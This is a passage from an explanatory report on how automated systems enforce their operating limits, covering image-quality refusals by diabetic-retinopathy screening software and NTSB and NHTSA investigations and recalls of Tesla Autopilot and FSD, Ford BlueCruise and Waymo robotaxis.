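- If the clinic refers everyone without a result, 295 of the 313 sick patients reach an ophthalmologist, or 94%.

Makers and researchers usually report the first kind of figure. It describes the software's accuracy only when it gives an answer, so a clinic manager who expected the system to find 90% of the clinic's sick patients would be badly mistaken. The third figure is the most relevant to patient safety, but achieving it would require the clinic to refer 900 patients, more than half of the total, including 571 referred only because they had no result.

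Among patients whose images the device refused, 23% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those who got a result. A clinic that sent the refused patients home would therefore be failing to refer a group with more disease than average.

The study also shows that users can easily go beyond a product's approved use. Staff photographed 2.3% of cases with a Zeiss camera. The youngest patient was six, although Poschkamp and colleagues note that the products' European approvals do not cover children. The only refusals they report were for missing or poor images.

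### A lower threshold instead of a stricter check

RetCAD marks an image as unsuitable if its quality score is below 25 out of 100, but still gives it a disease score from 0 to 5, so the clinic can decide how cautious to be. Poschkamp and colleagues tested the maker's referral threshold and a much lower one, under which the clinic would refer anyone with a disease score above 0.1. The last row of this table is calculated from their figures and assumes that the clinic refers everyone without a result.

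| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's threshold | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 1,145 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | 90.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 52.7% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Sick patients who reach an ophthalmologist | 94% | 75% | 95% |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD would have sent about as many sick patients to an ophthalmologist as IDx-DR, with 134 fewer referrals overall. A system can therefore avoid missing disease in poor photographs either by applying a strict quality check or by reading the photographs and referring patients who show even slight signs of disease.

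The comparison probably makes RetCAD look better than it is, because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients on whom they tested it. RetCAD's maker also provided the analyses for free, though the team says it had no influence on the findings. A quality check is still useful, since RetCAD's accuracy rose with its image-quality score.

### What a refusal costs

How strict an image check should be depends on what happens to the patients it refuses. If an ophthalmologist works on site, a strict check delays each refused patient by perhaps half an hour. In rural Punjab, Duggal and colleagues tried to follow up 64 referred patients and reached 28. Only nine of those had gone for a further examination, five of them to places without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The system had found signs of disease in these patients, and people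 whose only problem is a blurred photograph may be even less likely to make the journey.

Counting every referral as a patient caught, as the 94% in the German example does, is therefore too optimistic where few people attend their referral appointments. A strict image check also does the most harm in these places, because a clinic with poor lighting and many older patients will have more images refused, and its patients may live furthest from a specialist. A more lenient check would give more patients a same-day result, but some of the results would be wrong.

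Better photographs reduce the number of refusals without this trade-off. Duggal and colleagues sealed the examination room's windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened without drops, and gave the optometrists 15 days of training. Human graders found only 7.3% of eyes ungradable. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the dark room helped, but covering windows costs little compared with sending a fifth of patients to another clinic.

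Mammography systems also refused images in the studies described earlier, but less often. They refused images from about 7% of women in the live Scottish study and about 2% of the stored Swiss examinations. Radiologists read these mammograms as usual, so no woman had to travel because of a refusal.

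## Crash investigations and recalls of driving systems

The public record of a driving system usually begins with a crash or a near miss, so it shows how an operating limit failed but rarely how often the limit worked. An eye clinic, by contrast, can count the photographs its software rejected.

Two US agencies produce most of these records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, which manufacturers and other agencies can reject. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. Manufacturers usually carry out a software recall by sending an update over the air, so the cars may not have to go to a garage.

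The four systems below had different limits, and each failed in a different way.

| System | Limit the maker stated | What the software enforced | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Highways and limited-access roads, with an attentive driver | Lane markings it could follow; a weak check for hands on the wheel | A driver used it on a highway with crossing traffic |
| Ford BlueCruise | Mapped highways, with an attentive driver | Location; a camera check of where the driver is looking | Neither car nor driver reacted to stationary vehicles at night |
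| Tesla Full Self-Driving | A supervising driver; poor visibility can impair the cameras | A warning when the cameras are impaired | The warning came too late or not at all |
| Waymo | A set service area, with pauses in severe weather | Location; weather limits | A car slowed for a flooded lane and then drove in |

### Autopilot and recommendation H-17-41

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In 2016, Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software didn't restrict it to those roads.

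On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. The road was a divided highway that other vehicles could cross at ordinary junctions. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, yet drivers could use it on such roads. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. In about 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

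The board's main response was recommendation H-17-41. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it called for makers to build in a safeguard that prevents drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. Such a safeguard would be an interlock. The board also asked makers for a better way to check that drivers are paying attention (H-17-42) and asked federal regulators to verify that the safeguards exist (H-17-38).

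The NTSB sent H-17-41 to six makers: Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, said in February 2020 that five had responded favourably and Tesla had ignored the board. A favourable response meant only that a maker was working on the problem, so it doesn't show that the maker built a lock.

In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car's driver died in much the same way as the driver near Williston. Tesla told the investigators that operating limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system.

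This argument has some merit, because the driver can see the road, is legally responsible for the car and may know that a stored map is out of date. But SAE's definitions give driver assistance an operational design domain, and a driver can't judge whether a road suits the system without knowing what the system fails to detect. The NTSB adds that people monitor automation poorly, which decades of research in other industries had already shown.

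In January 2016, four months before the Williston crash, a Tesla software update capped Autopilot's speed on residential roads and on roads without a central divider. Tesla could probably also have used the type of road to decide whether to let Autopilot switch on at all.

The outcome of H-17-41 is unclear. The NTSB lists it beside H-17-43, a companion recommendation to trade associations, and gives a closing date of 15 September 2024 after the two. That date may apply only to H-17-43, and the entry doesn't include the board's verdict on the manufacturers' replies.

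NHTSA took a less strict approach than the NTSB had recommended. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The update added more prominent alerts and extra checks for drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but it did not confine the feature to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

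### BlueCruise and the limits of a map lock

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on highways that Ford has mapped in advance, and the software returns control to the driver when an approved stretch ends. Autopilot lacked a similar lock, which could have kept it switched off near Williston.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 happened on interstate highways where Ford allowed the feature, so the lock did not prevent them. The details below come from NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a summary of the board's findings from 31 March 2026.

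| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph in a work zone, normally 55 |
| Speed of the Ford | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Obstacle | One stationary car in the centre lane | Two stationary cars in the left lane |
| State of the Ford driver | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
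| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. This is difficult for driver assistance, because the vehicle the system was following suddenly moves aside and reveals a stationary one.

The board found that the Ford's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. BlueCruise's cruise control didn't help either. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that it ignores stationary objects when the car is travelling above 62 mph, so that the car doesn't brake suddenly for bridges and roadside signs. Cars pass far more signs than stopped vehicles, so most responses to stationary objects would be false alarms, as with the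 monitors tested in laboratories.

On some roads where the feature is allowed, drivers can legally go too fast for the cruise control to respond to a stopped car. The speed limit on the San Antonio stretch, for example, was 70 mph. A map lock could prevent this only by excluding every highway with a limit above 62 mph, which would make the product much less useful. A speed cap would be more precise, and the board recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for manufacturers to set maximum speeds based on what their systems can do.

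Speed is a recorded condition and one of the easiest to enforce. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could already adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without turning it on, and they could set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. If the Philadelphia driver had used it at that loosest setting, and it had recognised the work zone's limit, the car could still have cruised at 65 mph, too fast for the cruise control to respond to stationary objects.

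The NTSB concluded that if the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph, its warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about 2.6 times as much distance to brake from 72 mph as from 45 mph.

The board also criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. A work-zone restriction is harder to enforce than a speed cap. Software can identify a work zone from the map if the road authority publishes the closure and the map is up to date, but otherwise the car has to recognise cones and temporary signs.

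BlueCruise's other safeguard is a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. A brief glance at the road reset its timer, so the San Antonio driver could look away repeatedly if he glanced up in between. He received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

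Ford argues in its defence that drivers must pay attention and that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. The company also noted that the board found no quality defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The board did name the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and other drivers who had swerved moments earlier showed that an alert person could avoid the stopped cars.

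But Ford had reason to expect inattention. Jacobs reports that in an early trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system switched off, and a quarter assumed the car could steer itself without lane markings. Ford says it redesigned its displays and alerts before launch to deal with such confusion.

The board asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, to tighten the speed tolerance and to improve the eye-tracking. These recommendations cover only new vehicles, so cars already on the road would stay as they are unless Ford chose to update them. A new federal standard for emergency braking addresses crashes like these two, but it doesn't become mandatory until 2029.

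### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more advanced system. It steers, brakes and makes turns on almost any road while the driver supervises. A map lock does little for FSD because the important limits concern visibility, which the car has to sense.

Tesla began removing radar from this task in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced software that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls a degradation detection system. The software is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired the cameras, and then warn the driver. NHTSA's later questions about training data and classification thresholds suggest that the system works much like other runtime monitors.

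NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. The fatal crash, in which a Tesla hit a pedestrian, happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to the agency until June 2024.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency identified further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert immediately before impact is almost useless because the driver needs time to react and the car needs distance to stop. At 60 mph, a car travels about 40 metres if the driver takes a second and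 a half to react, then roughly another 40 metres before it stops on a dry road with the brakes fully on.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update might have prevented them, and the analysis gives no reason to think it would have helped in the other six.

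NHTSA closed PE24031 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that often precedes a recall. The new investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, up from an estimated 2.4 million in the first stage.

The agency's questions to Tesla are unusually specific about the operating envelope. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it asked for:

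- the conditions in which FSD stays on, those in which it hands control back, and those it cannot recognise
- the time between an obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the handover
- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the number of correct and incorrect results from two versions of the detector, and the threshold each one uses
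- any changes made to reduce false braking, and what they cost in missed detections

An engineer would need much the same figures to write an enforceable visibility limit, and the regulator was still trying to obtain them about five years after Tesla began switching to cameras alone.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had weakened its warning. In 2024, the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with frequent alarms, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss, particularly for someone who trusts the car.

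Tesla's public statements made FSD's stated limit hard to identify. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise. But Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also claimed that FSD could drive in a whiteout. NHTSA asked whether these statements match what the system can do.

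Some critics blame the removal of radar, which fog and glare affect much less than cameras. A second type of sensor could let the car check its camera data. But the Ford crashes show that radar is not enough, because cars using BlueCruise, which has both radar and cameras, still hit stationary vehicles.

Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026 or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. EA26002 was still open in mid-July, when *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) described a recall of 3.2 million vehicles as a possible outcome. It is unclear whether Tesla met the deadline or whether NHTSA had reached a decision by December. Tesla can also ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the public might see few of the figures even if Tesla replied in full.

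### Waymo and the flooded roads

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so the software has to detect hazards and respond to them. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt.

The car's perception seems to have worked, at least partly. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, the detector missed the condition or raised the alarm too late. A better flood detector alone would not have fixed the defect in the recalled car.

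Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). As an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, including by limiting access to areas prone to flash floods. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could change the whole fleet at once. A maker of mammography software can't do that if each hospital controls when it installs updates.

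These limits did not hold for long. On 20 May, a Waymo in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, and a video showed another stalled in water that reached nearly to its headlights. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities while continuing as normal elsewhere. (A later local report says that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 cars nationwide, which seems to confuse the recall with the pause.)

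In the Atlanta incidents, the rain may not have reached the level at which Waymo stops its service, or the map may not have marked those streets as likely to flood. Either is plausible, because a limit based on forecasts and maps applies to a whole area, while flooding can depend on a single blocked drain. The weather limit is a recorded condition used as a proxy for water depth, which the car has to sense.

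Being too cautious also caused trouble. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane at standing water while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Either the car could not detect that the water was shallow, or its software did not let it proceed on that assumption.

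When it published the recall, NHTSA said that the final remedy was still being developed and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September with alerts that respond faster to heavy rain and software that is better at detecting and steering around floodwater, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It isn't clear whether these changes are the final remedy.

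A storm in San Francisco on 18 November tested the newer precautions. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), one car still blocked a flooded junction, another was disabled elsewhere in the city, and the company suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the flooded streets.

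This may still be an improvement, since a car that stops at the edge of a flood is safer than one that drives into it. But the accounts don't establish how the disabled car stopped. The recall also concerned higher-speed roads, so a problem on a city street could have a different cause.

In July, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) over a similar weakness. Its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

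In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It said three of the company's cars had separately driven into restricted construction zones, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The Machine Record reports this sequence in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488, while another report gives 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

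The state's ban replaced a limit that the cars enforced badly with one they can enforce almost perfectly, because it depends only on location. But passengers lose freeway trips even when every lane is open.

### What crash records leave out

None of these cases shows how dangerous a system is overall, because measuring that requires knowing how far the cars drove and in what conditions. Nine FSD crashes in poor visibility could be many or few, depending on how often drivers used FSD in those conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but miles driven in fog or glare would be more useful. Waymo's flood incidents should be compared with the number of flooded roads its cars encountered, which no public record gives.

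Makers' own exposure figures also need care. Jacobs reports that Ford told NHTSA of nine crashes in hands-free mode and cited more than half a billion miles of BlueCruise driving, or about one crash per 55 million miles. US police record roughly one crash per half a million miles on all roads, so BlueCruise would appear to be about 100 times safer. Highways are safer than other roads, but that can't plausibly explain so large a difference. Ford's nine crashes came from reports that drivers had filed, so the count most likely misses most crashes. Ford has since announced a billion hands-free miles (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*), but a larger mileage doesn't make the crash count more complete.

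Both federal agencies found gaps in crash reporting. Ford's cars do not send the company direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag inflating, so Ford may learn of a crash late or never. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database of driver-assistance crashes is probably incomplete, and that makers differ in how many crashes they report and where they get their information. A maker whose cars report every airbag inflation could therefore look worse than one that doesn't receive this data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

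Early accounts of a crash can also be wrong about its cause. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that the NTSB later found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A count of deaths caused by FSD would have included this one if it had relied on the first news stories.

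Crashes that a system prevented are even harder to count. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports Waymo's claim, based on its own data from 170 million driverless miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That could be true even if the cars also drive into floods, because few of those miles involve flooding.

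A working lock leaves even less evidence, because nobody files a report when BlueCruise won't switch on in a residential street. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record, among other things, each time the system blocks an attempt to switch it on. Those records would show how often drivers try to go beyond the limits and how often the lock stops them. The request replaces earlier ones for better data, dating back to 2017, and the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable on the day it issued the new request.
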